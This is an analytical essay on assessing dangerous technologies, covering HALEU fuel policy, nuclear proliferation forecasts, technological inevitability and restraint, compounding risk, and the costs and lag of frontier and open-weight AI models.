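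They want the weapons laboratories to study the question again and independent experts to check the result. In the meantime, they favour limiting the enrichment of power reactor fuel to between 10 and 12%, which they expect to have only modest economic costs for many designs. If companies keep using more highly enriched fuel, they want large quantities of it to have the same protection as HEU. American rules currently put HALEU in Category II, where the aim is to detect a theft early, and comparable quantities of HEU in Category I, where guards must prevent the theft.

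The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, disputed the article in an open letter to the journal's editor. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the article's technical case unconvincing. They also argued that a ceiling should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that a lower ceiling would do real damage to useful reactor designs.

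Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, took a middle position in January 2025, replying that the risk depends on the reactor type and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. She planned to ask the National Academies for a study, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a report from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) still considered the risks under-assessed and noted that some projects would need tens of tonnes of the fuel.

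Meanwhile the investment has gone ahead, and in February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a HALEU fuel factory at Oak Ridge for 40 years. Nuclear News' *NRC grants license for TRISO-X fuel manufacturing using HALEU* (2026) describes it as a Category II facility, the level of protection that Kemp and colleagues consider too low for large quantities of HALEU.

Most of the replacement fuel in the research reactor programme is also HALEU, and NNSA expects use and exports of HALEU to rise as conversions continue. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists both converting research reactors to HALEU and producing up to 1.5 tonnes of HALEU oxide for advanced reactors as priorities. These aims are compatible if quantity matters as much as enrichment. Replacing a research reactor's HEU with a small amount of HALEU reduces the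 danger, but using tonnes of HALEU in place of ordinary power reactor fuel may increase it.

Outsiders cannot settle the technical dispute because the best evidence is secret, but they can compare the consequences of each possible mistake. If governments demand stronger protection now and the fuel turns out to be safe, they will have wasted money on guards and can relax the rules. If they wait and the fuel turns out to be dangerous, they will have to redesign reactors or protect them at many sites, some abroad. This favours strict rules at the start. The main argument against them is that a small reactor may need almost as many guards as a large one, so strict rules could make the smallest designs uneconomic.

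Small reactors do not have to use HALEU, because several designs are scaled-down versions of today's reactors and run on ordinary fuel. These designs keep much of the advantage of small size without making it normal for countries to enrich uranium to nearly 20%. For designs that do need HALEU, suppliers could deliver the fuel ready to use and take it back afterwards, so that customers would have no reason to make it, though they would still hold the material while the reactor was running.

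### Developing the protection first

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as their design. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones, a strategy he called differential technological development. Toby Ord, another philosopher, supports it in *The Precipice* (2020), partly because preventing a risky technology altogether may be too hard. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has added that economic growth must eventually level off, so in the very long run the order of inventions may matter more than how fast they arrive.

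In nuclear power, this could mean working out how to inspect a new kind of plant before anyone builds it. A Department of Energy programme helps designers of advanced reactors plan for international inspections from the start, an approach known as safeguards by design. Adding a camera or a measuring point to a drawing is much easier than adding one to a working reactor. The department also plans to test new safeguards methods on an enrichment training platform. For laser enrichment, inspectors would ideally have proven methods before the Paducah plant opens.

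Speeding up protective technology is usually the more practical part of the strategy, because delaying a harmful technology requires control over nearly everyone who might develop it. But the same research can help with both protection and harm. Learning how a virus evades a vaccine may help someone improve the vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Protective technology also has to reach the people who need it, so inventing a vaccine a year before an outbreak achieves little if no factory can make it.

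The strategy works best where a sponsor can pay for protection separately and the protection would be little help to an attacker. Better detectors of nuclear material meet both conditions fairly well. Tools that search software for weaknesses do not, because defenders and attackers can use the same results.

### Protecting the targets

Once a technology has escaped, as Coruna did, the remaining option is to make its use less harmful.

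On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks involving AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Nobody can withdraw the open models now that they have been released. But the centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Organisations can therefore do a great deal to protect themselves without knowing who the attackers are.

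This is encouraging, but it describes only the attacks the centre had seen so far, and a new method might get past the same precautions. Many organisations also neglect the basics. If precautions stop 95% of attacks but AI lets attackers try twenty times as often, as many attacks will succeed as before anyone took precautions. This calculation overstates the risk where one software update blocks every repeat of the same attack, but it is more realistic where attackers keep trying different people until one makes a mistake.

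Protecting the targets also moves the cost from the makers of a technology to its possible victims, some of whom cannot afford it. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to provide updates or paying to defend hospitals and other essential services.

Relying on defence instead of containment works only if the victims can survive and recover. A company can restore its files from a backup, but no amount of good practice would protect a city from a nuclear weapon. Biology falls in between, since vaccines, clean air and early detection can limit an outbreak but may come too late for the first victims. An assessor should therefore recommend defence in place of containment only where people could recover from the worst likely harm. Where they could not, defence is still worth having, but governments also need to keep trying to control the technology.

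### Matching changes to weaknesses

Most technologies have more than one weakness, so an assessor will usually need to combine several of these changes.

| Weakness found in the assessment | Changes to consider | When they are likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The technology runs on a material that could make a weapon | Switch to a safer material and remove the old stock | No substitute performs well enough, or the new material is dangerous in large quantities |
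| Many countries need the product and could learn to make it | Guarantee supply, or sell sealed equipment | Customers distrust the supplier, or staff steal the design |
| Outsiders cannot tell civilian from military use | Put the sensitive step under joint or international ownership | A country already has a lead and will not give it up |
| Commercial success would encourage imitators | Review the risk before investment, with the power to refuse | No agency accepts responsibility, or the technology can move abroad |
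| Mistakes appear only after owners have committed large sums | Use smaller standard units, order a few first and license in stages | Buyers order in bulk, or small units spread dangerous fuel |
| Harmful uses are advancing faster than protection | Pay for detection, safeguards and defences early | The same research helps attackers, or nobody deploys the protection |
| Copies are cheap and already widespread | Protect the likely targets and prepare for recovery | Targets neglect the basics, or the harm is too great to recover from |

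## Telling a worst case from an inevitable outcome

Changing a technology makes sense only if the change could prevent the outcome people fear, and people often argue that nothing could. In the 1960s, for example, most experts on nuclear weapons thought many more countries would inevitably get them. An assessor needs a way to check such claims.

An outcome is possible if at least one course of action still open could lead to it. It is probable if the way people are expected to behave is likely to lead to it. It is inevitable only if every course still open leads to it. A worst case is the most harmful possible outcome, so it may be neither probable nor inevitable. Some outcomes are inevitable. Countries that have run nuclear reactors, for example, will have to look after the used fuel for many generations, even if they close every reactor tomorrow.

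People who argue that a possible disaster is inevitable usually start from the fact that a technology could cause it. They add that somebody would gain from building the technology, or would be reckless enough to use it, and conclude that somebody eventually will because the world is large and the future is long. This conclusion assumes that nobody can remove the gain, stop the reckless person or limit the damage. People who say "we cannot stop it" also tend to leave out who "we" are. Governments acting together may be able to stop a technology that none of them could stop alone.

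### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies mostly adapt to it. The best evidence for it is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples. If one of the inventors had given up, another would usually have produced the same invention soon afterward.

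Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* makes this view more precise. His "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture covers general capabilities such as flight rather than particular machines such as the jet airliner. It is plausible because one successful inventor is enough, so preventing a capability would require everyone to hold back indefinitely.

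*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would follow if an invention were catastrophic. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

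His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

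- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

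| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from everyday materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors could cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | Nuclear arsenals so exposed that whoever strikes first wins |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action | Global warming several times more severe than the real kind |
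| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intended | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Type 1 is the hardest to prevent by persuasion. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could easily do it, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take for a given technology to cause a catastrophe. Halving their number lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), which is 5% of a range of six orders and 10% of a range of three.

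The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom says it does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the world could still avoid devastation by restricting certain research, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more closely or governing the world more effectively. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. To illustrate the third, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time.

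Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such measures. This omission is a serious gap for anyone who wants to act on the argument, because a government that could watch everyone all the time might itself become a catastrophe that would be very hard to correct. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for dangerous technologies early, but it cannot show that permanent surveillance would be the lesser evil.

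### Technologies that people gave up or left alone

If determinism were right, it should be hard to find useful technologies that people knew about but did not pursue. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many candidates. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, beginning with long delays. The flying shuttle was a simple device, but weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced it in 1733. People in England did not adopt mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

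Other cases are closer to deliberate restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never went beyond planning. Treaties helped to end the weather modification that the United States had attempted during the Vietnam War. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

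Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built get little attention, while dangerous new weapons are hard to forget. In hindsight, people are also tempted to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. He admits that the motives are often difficult to establish. Some projects did end because they seemed too expensive, unworkable or redundant, and others ended because of political infighting. Concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few cases.

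AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. This excludes the flying shuttle, which nobody resisted, and most projects that were simply too expensive. The group's early case studies covered geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

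These collections refute the claim that people always build whatever would benefit them. They cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where people gave in to temptation. Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 cases and says many of them need much more investigation.

### How a pesticide became a nerve agent

The V-series nerve agents grew out of civilian research on pesticides. Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer describe a less automatic process than that origin suggests, which weakens what looks like strong evidence for determinism. Their case study, written for Tucker's 2010 volume, is based largely on files from Britain's National Archives.

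By the early 1950s, scientists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare laboratory, were running out of promising ideas. In January 1951 an official at the Ministry of Supply asked the chemical industry's trade association to pass on anything unusually toxic. The request produced little, partly because companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. In 1953 the ministry tried again, writing to some firms directly and to 25 others through the association. It began identifying substances by code number, so that Porton would not know which firm had supplied them. The main letter said the purpose was protection against new weapons, a claim McLeish and Balmer call disingenuous.

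The key substance was a pesticide from a subsidiary of the chemical company ICI. It probably reached Porton in late 1952 or early 1953, which a ministry official credited to the government's efforts to stay in contact with industry. ICI put it on the market in 1954 but withdrew it a few years later because it was too dangerous for farm workers. Without the ministry's interest, work on the substance might have ended then. Glaxo and Shell told officials that they looked for products relatively safe for people, and so had little reason to make or study the kind of substance Porton wanted.

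McLeish and Balmer conclude that the pesticide was "not preordained" to become a weapon. A network of officials, military scientists and companies had to make it into one. McLeish and Balmer therefore want governments to regulate chemicals by purpose as well as by lists of substances, which soon go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by banning any toxic chemical that someone develops or keeps for a prohibited purpose.

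Their account explains convincingly how the weapon came about, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have prevented it. At least three companies independently discovered the same family of pesticides in 1952 and 1953, and Britain was not the only country looking for new chemical weapons. If Porton had missed the discovery, scientists elsewhere might well have made the connection. By the late 1950s, France and the Soviet Union had learned the secret.

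The discovery may have been close to inevitable, but stockpiling was not, and governments made different choices. Britain decided in 1956 not to produce nerve agents on a large scale, while the United States chose a V-agent for large-scale production the following year. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

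### Is restraint only delay?

A determinist can reply that restraint only delays a technology. Weavers eventually got the flying shuttle, and England got its sawmills. Bostrom's completion conjecture has no deadline, so a technology going unbuilt for 500 years is not evidence against it.

The conjecture has no deadline, which protects it from refutation but makes it much less useful. A government deciding what to do in the next 20 years needs to know whether a capability will arrive in 10 years or 1,000. Delay can also be valuable if it lets protection arrive before the danger, which is the aim of Bostrom's differential technological development.

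The conjecture also doesn't predict who will have a capability or what they will do with it. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and no country has used one in war since August of that year. The conjecture doesn't imply that a capability will last, either. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests that a country could lose much of its ability to build a bomb if it stopped training designers, although Bostrom writes that people cannot uninvent things.

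The determinist's reply is more persuasive when safety depends on restraint lasting indefinitely. Bostrom gave laser enrichment of uranium as an example of research the world would do well to discourage, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. Seven years after his paper, the United States licensed the Paducah laser plant. Lasting restraint requires each new government, company and generation of engineers to hold back, and one of them may choose not to.

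### Sixty years of nuclear forecasts

The spread of nuclear weapons is a good test, because governments and scholars have been predicting it since the 1940s. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviews six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. Most of the early forecasts treated further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. Two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 but did not want one. By 1966 Beaton had become one of the most pessimistic forecasters. The table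 compares four of the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Countries named | Those that have ever built nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build them within five years | France, China, India |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | 8 that might have them within a decade | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| Beaton, 1966 | 8 that might get them between 1975 and 1985 | Pakistan, South Africa |
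| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and incentives to develop nuclear explosives | Pakistan, South Africa |

The forecasters were better at identifying countries that might build the bomb than at predicting which ones would. Yusuf finds that their lists of suspects included every country that eventually built it, but also many that never did. Forecasters sometimes underestimated a country's progress, too. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

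Yusuf attributes much of the early pessimism to a focus on technology at the expense of intent. McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy did rate motives, describing China's as high, Israel's as moderate to high, and those of most other countries as low or unclear. Kennedy's public remark a month later left out these distinctions, so listeners took the number of countries that could build a bomb as the number that would. The small number that have built one is even more striking if Kemp is right that technology stopped being a serious barrier long ago.

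Montgomery attributes the slow pace to negative feedback, in which a change provokes responses that reduce it. He calls the resulting balance "quasi-homeostasis", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Governments tightened export controls when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and again after exposing Khan's network. Montgomery expects a similar reaction if 3D printing or AI makes nuclear weapons significantly easier to get. The feedback also works against disarmament. Only South Africa has given up nuclear weapons that it had built and fully controlled.

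This describes the past well, but the feedback depends on people noticing a change and having time to respond. A centrifuge plant took years to build, which gave other countries many chances to discover it. A technology that spread in weeks might not give them any. Feedback also requires governments to be willing to act together, so Montgomery's pattern could end even if the technology stayed the same.

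The low number of nuclear states does not prove that the danger was small, either, because a world with few of them could still have come close to disaster. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that past proliferation was less benign than the absence of nuclear war suggests.

### Did the warnings help to prove themselves wrong?

Kennedy gave his warning while explaining why he wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and he made part of it conditional with the words "unless we are successful". Five months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Kennedy's forecast did not come true, but if these efforts kept countries from building the bomb, it was useful as a warning of what could have happened without them.

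There is some evidence for this. Yusuf finds that American security guarantees and threats of punishment held several countries back from nuclear weapons over the long term. In the 1970s, after India's test revived fears of rapid spread, the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons work. Both were on the CIA's 1975 list and had serious reasons to want a bomb.

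But some countries never wanted nuclear weapons, so the warnings cannot be the reason they didn't build them. Canada had decided against them before Kennedy spoke, and McNamara had already doubted that several countries on his own list were motivated to build them. Potter, in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, complains that later predictions of a nuclear "cascade" also rested on assumptions that took little account of research into why countries had given up the option. The warnings probably prevented some of the spread they predicted and exaggerated the rest, but nobody can measure how much of each.

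A forecaster who warns of a disaster is hard to judge, because they can claim to have been right if it happens and claim that the warning worked if it doesn't. An assessor can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one for what will happen if governments carry on as they are and another for what will happen if they take a named step. Afterwards, the assessor will at least know which forecast to check.

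Predictions that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. A government that believes its rivals are certain to build a weapon has a strong reason to build it first. Fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, although Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that a shared belief in continual proliferation leads experts to recommend faster or more intense versions of past policies and to overlook new ones.

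### When a small risk adds up to certainty

Some arguments for inevitability depend only on time. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of disaster is therefore about 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years, and it keeps getting closer to 100%. People who call nuclear war "only a matter of time" usually have something like this in mind.

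The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk never falls. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.29 over all time, so the chance that the disaster ever happens is only about 25%. Nearly all of that risk comes in the first century.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 500 years | Chance for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
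| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and falls to 1 in 200 after a century, 1 in 300 after two, and so on | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 50 years | 42% | 52% | 52% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 20 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Even if the yearly risk keeps falling toward zero, disaster can still be certain in the end if the risk falls too slowly, as in the second row. For disaster not to be certain, the yearly risks must add up to a finite total, so the risk can't level off above zero, even at a very low level. A risk that fell quickly to 0.1% a year and stayed there would still add up to near certainty over several thousand years.

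Whether an outcome is inevitable in this sense therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk. They have sometimes done so with nuclear war. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Once both superpowers had missiles on submarines, neither could expect to destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack, so each had less reason to strike first. The risk could rise again if someone found an easy way to track submarines.

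Experience is a poor guide to the size of such a risk. The world has gone 81 years without another nuclear attack. If the risk had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 44% chance of no attack. A risk of 3% a year would have left only an 8% chance, so the record is evidence against a risk that high, but it is too short to separate 1% from 0.1%. An assessor should be suspicious of anyone who compounds a guessed yearly risk over centuries and presents the result as a finding.

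### A test for inevitability

To find out whether an outcome is inevitable, an assessor can list everything that has to be true for it to happen, separate the physical facts from the choices, and ask who could make each choice differently. If a realistic course of action would make any of those conditions false, the outcome is not inevitable. Here is how the test might have worked for Kennedy's warning in 1963.

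| Condition for 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Fact or choice? | Who could break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries are able to produce nuclear material | Mostly a fact, though exporters could choose whom to help | Exporters, but only for a time |
| Their governments want nuclear weapons | Choice | The governments, or allies who offer to protect them |
| Countries respond to a neighbour's bomb by building their own | Choice | The neighbours, through a treaty with inspections |
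| Building a bomb brings little punishment | Choice | The superpowers and major trading partners |

Three of the four conditions depended on choices, and Canada had already shown that a country able to build nuclear weapons might not want them. An assessor in 1963 could not have known that fewer than ten countries would still have them six decades later, but could have said that their spread was not inevitable.

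Such a course is a realistic way out only if somebody has the power to take it, a reason to do so and enough time. A treaty that every major government would have to sign by next year would hardly qualify. If a way out exists but nobody is likely to take it, the assessor should call the outcome avoidable but probable. This is more alarming than calling it "possible". It is also more useful than calling it "inevitable", because the assessor can then identify the people whose minds would have to change.

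The assessor must also check whether the outcome could happen in another way. Suppose a disaster needs five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and preventing any one of them prevents the disaster. But if there are three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 70%, and blocking one route still leaves two. Real conditions are seldom independent. A war, for example, could both make governments want a weapon and stop them from cooperating. Splitting a disaster's causes into a long list can also make any disaster look unlikely, so the numbers are only a rough check on the reasoning.

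An outcome that several governments could prevent today may become inevitable once a technology has built up the momentum that Hughes described, or once too many people have copies. After Coruna spread, some holders were practically certain to misuse it, since nobody could recall the copies. But they would not inevitably succeed against any particular phone, because its owner could install an update. An assessor should therefore state the exact outcome and the date of the judgement.

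### When to plan for the worst case anyway

An outcome can deserve preparation even if it is improbable. A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If there is a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, a precaution that halves that chance is worth up to $500 million. The case for a precaution is stronger if the harm is irreversible, because nobody will be able to learn from the mistake and do better next time.

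In 1942, during the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. Checking took only a few physicists' time. But calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Bostrom remarks that the world was lucky they made their mistake about Bravo's yield and not about igniting the atmosphere.

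Planning for the worst case is much harder to justify when the precaution is expensive or dangerous. In 1957 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 long-range missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had only four. Yusuf concludes that exaggerated estimates like this encouraged arms control but also gave the American security establishment a reason to build far more weapons than it needed for deterrence. Soviet planners then had their own worst case to prepare for because of those extra weapons.

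Acting on a worst case can also lead to deaths. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they feared weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. Earlier inspections and sanctions had already stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, and inspectors had returned in November 2002 and kept working until days before the invasion. More inspections would have been a much cheaper precaution, and governments could have reversed that decision if it had proved wrong.

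A precaution against one disaster can make another more likely. Bostrom imagines that Oppenheimer's team had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Waiting would have been the obvious choice if nobody else had been working on a bomb, but it might have let Nazi Germany get one first. An assessor who recommends preparing for a worst case should therefore set out what the preparation could cause and apply the same test to those effects.

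## Worked assessment: frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models available at a given time. To train a model, a developer uses specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet (a "closed" model) or publish them for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists the leading models on 3 December 2026 as Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

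A model can be fairly easy to contain before its weights are published and impossible to contain afterwards. An assessor therefore has to consider separately the costs of being the first to train a model, matching it later, copying its weights and running it at scale.

### Four different costs

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as training GPT-4 in 2023. This estimate may be too low. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would have risen about 65-fold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, when Poleg's chart ends. The chart relies on estimates from public information, and companies disclose so little about their newest models that the chart could easily omit the most expensive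 ones.

The final training run is also a small part of what the first developer spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating data and other research. Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

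As with the K-25 enrichment plant, the first developer's spending is a poor guide to what later entrants must spend. Denain and Wu took figures for two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their IPO filings. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's total. Their models were behind the leaders', so these figures, which exclude salaries, show the entry cost of a slightly older capability.

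Followers save money partly by learning from what the leaders publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers also save by buying training material later. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reports that a few leading American developers pay huge sums for new datasets and simulated training tasks, which followers later buy at a steep discount.

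But followers cannot skip the experiments. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. If MiniMax and Z.ai were just following a known recipe, their shares should be much higher. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). It would fit on a portable drive and could be downloaded in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

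Running the model is harder. The same article cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3, so many people who could download it could not run it on their own equipment. On a general index, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points lower than the top open model, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points lower.

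A small group could still rent the equipment. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a computer network cost about $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability. High running costs therefore limit how many copies the group can use at once, but do not stop it from using one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

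### How fast the computing requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A dollar also buys more AI chip performance, about 49% more each year since 2023 by Epoch AI's calculation. The table combines the two trends for a training run that costs $1 billion today.

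| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Years until $100 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A capability that only a few companies can afford today would be affordable to a small business in under five years even on the lowest estimate, and in about 18 months on the highest.

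The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one score, finds later models that reached the same score with less computation, and fits a line through them. An estimate based on a single test can be much higher, because a developer can train a small model to do well on that test and little else.

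The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computing power at larger scales, so a newcomer with a small budget gains less than the usual figures suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether training efficiency improves exponentially at all, arguing that many of the gains are adjustments to a particular set-up and that each set-up can be improved only so far.

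### How far open-weight models lag

Raschka measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. For each major release, he found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The lag shows no clear trend across earlier flagships. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

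The lag grows between releases, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Both measures compare only public models, and companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

Other tests show longer lags. AISI put the gap in cyberattack skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because nobody can train a model on questions they have not seen.

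AISI points out that the lag gives defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards, but a few months may not be enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Installing updates promptly is the main protection against tools like Coruna, but it does not help before the update arrives.

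### Who benefits from efficiency

Leading AI developers can keep their advantage even as costs fall. In a paper with Nicholas Brown, the computing-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that greater efficiency has two effects. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given capability. The "performance effect" lets every developer do more with the same budget, so those with the most chips can reach new capabilities first. If one developer has ten times as much computing power as another and both become three times as efficient, the first can still do ten times as much computing.

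Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows 5-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 3-fold a year, the leaders' effective computing grows 15-fold a year. A follower that always has a tenth as much would then lag the leaders by roughly ten months (log(10) / log(15) years).

A lag of four months would correspond to a gap of about 2.5-fold (15^(4/12)), which would mean that copying and other shortcuts have made up for most of the followers' shortage of computing. A lag of nine months, the middle of the range on private tests, would correspond to a gap of almost 8-fold, which would mean that the shortcuts have achieved little. An assessor's view of how well the followers are doing therefore depends heavily on which tests the assessor trusts.

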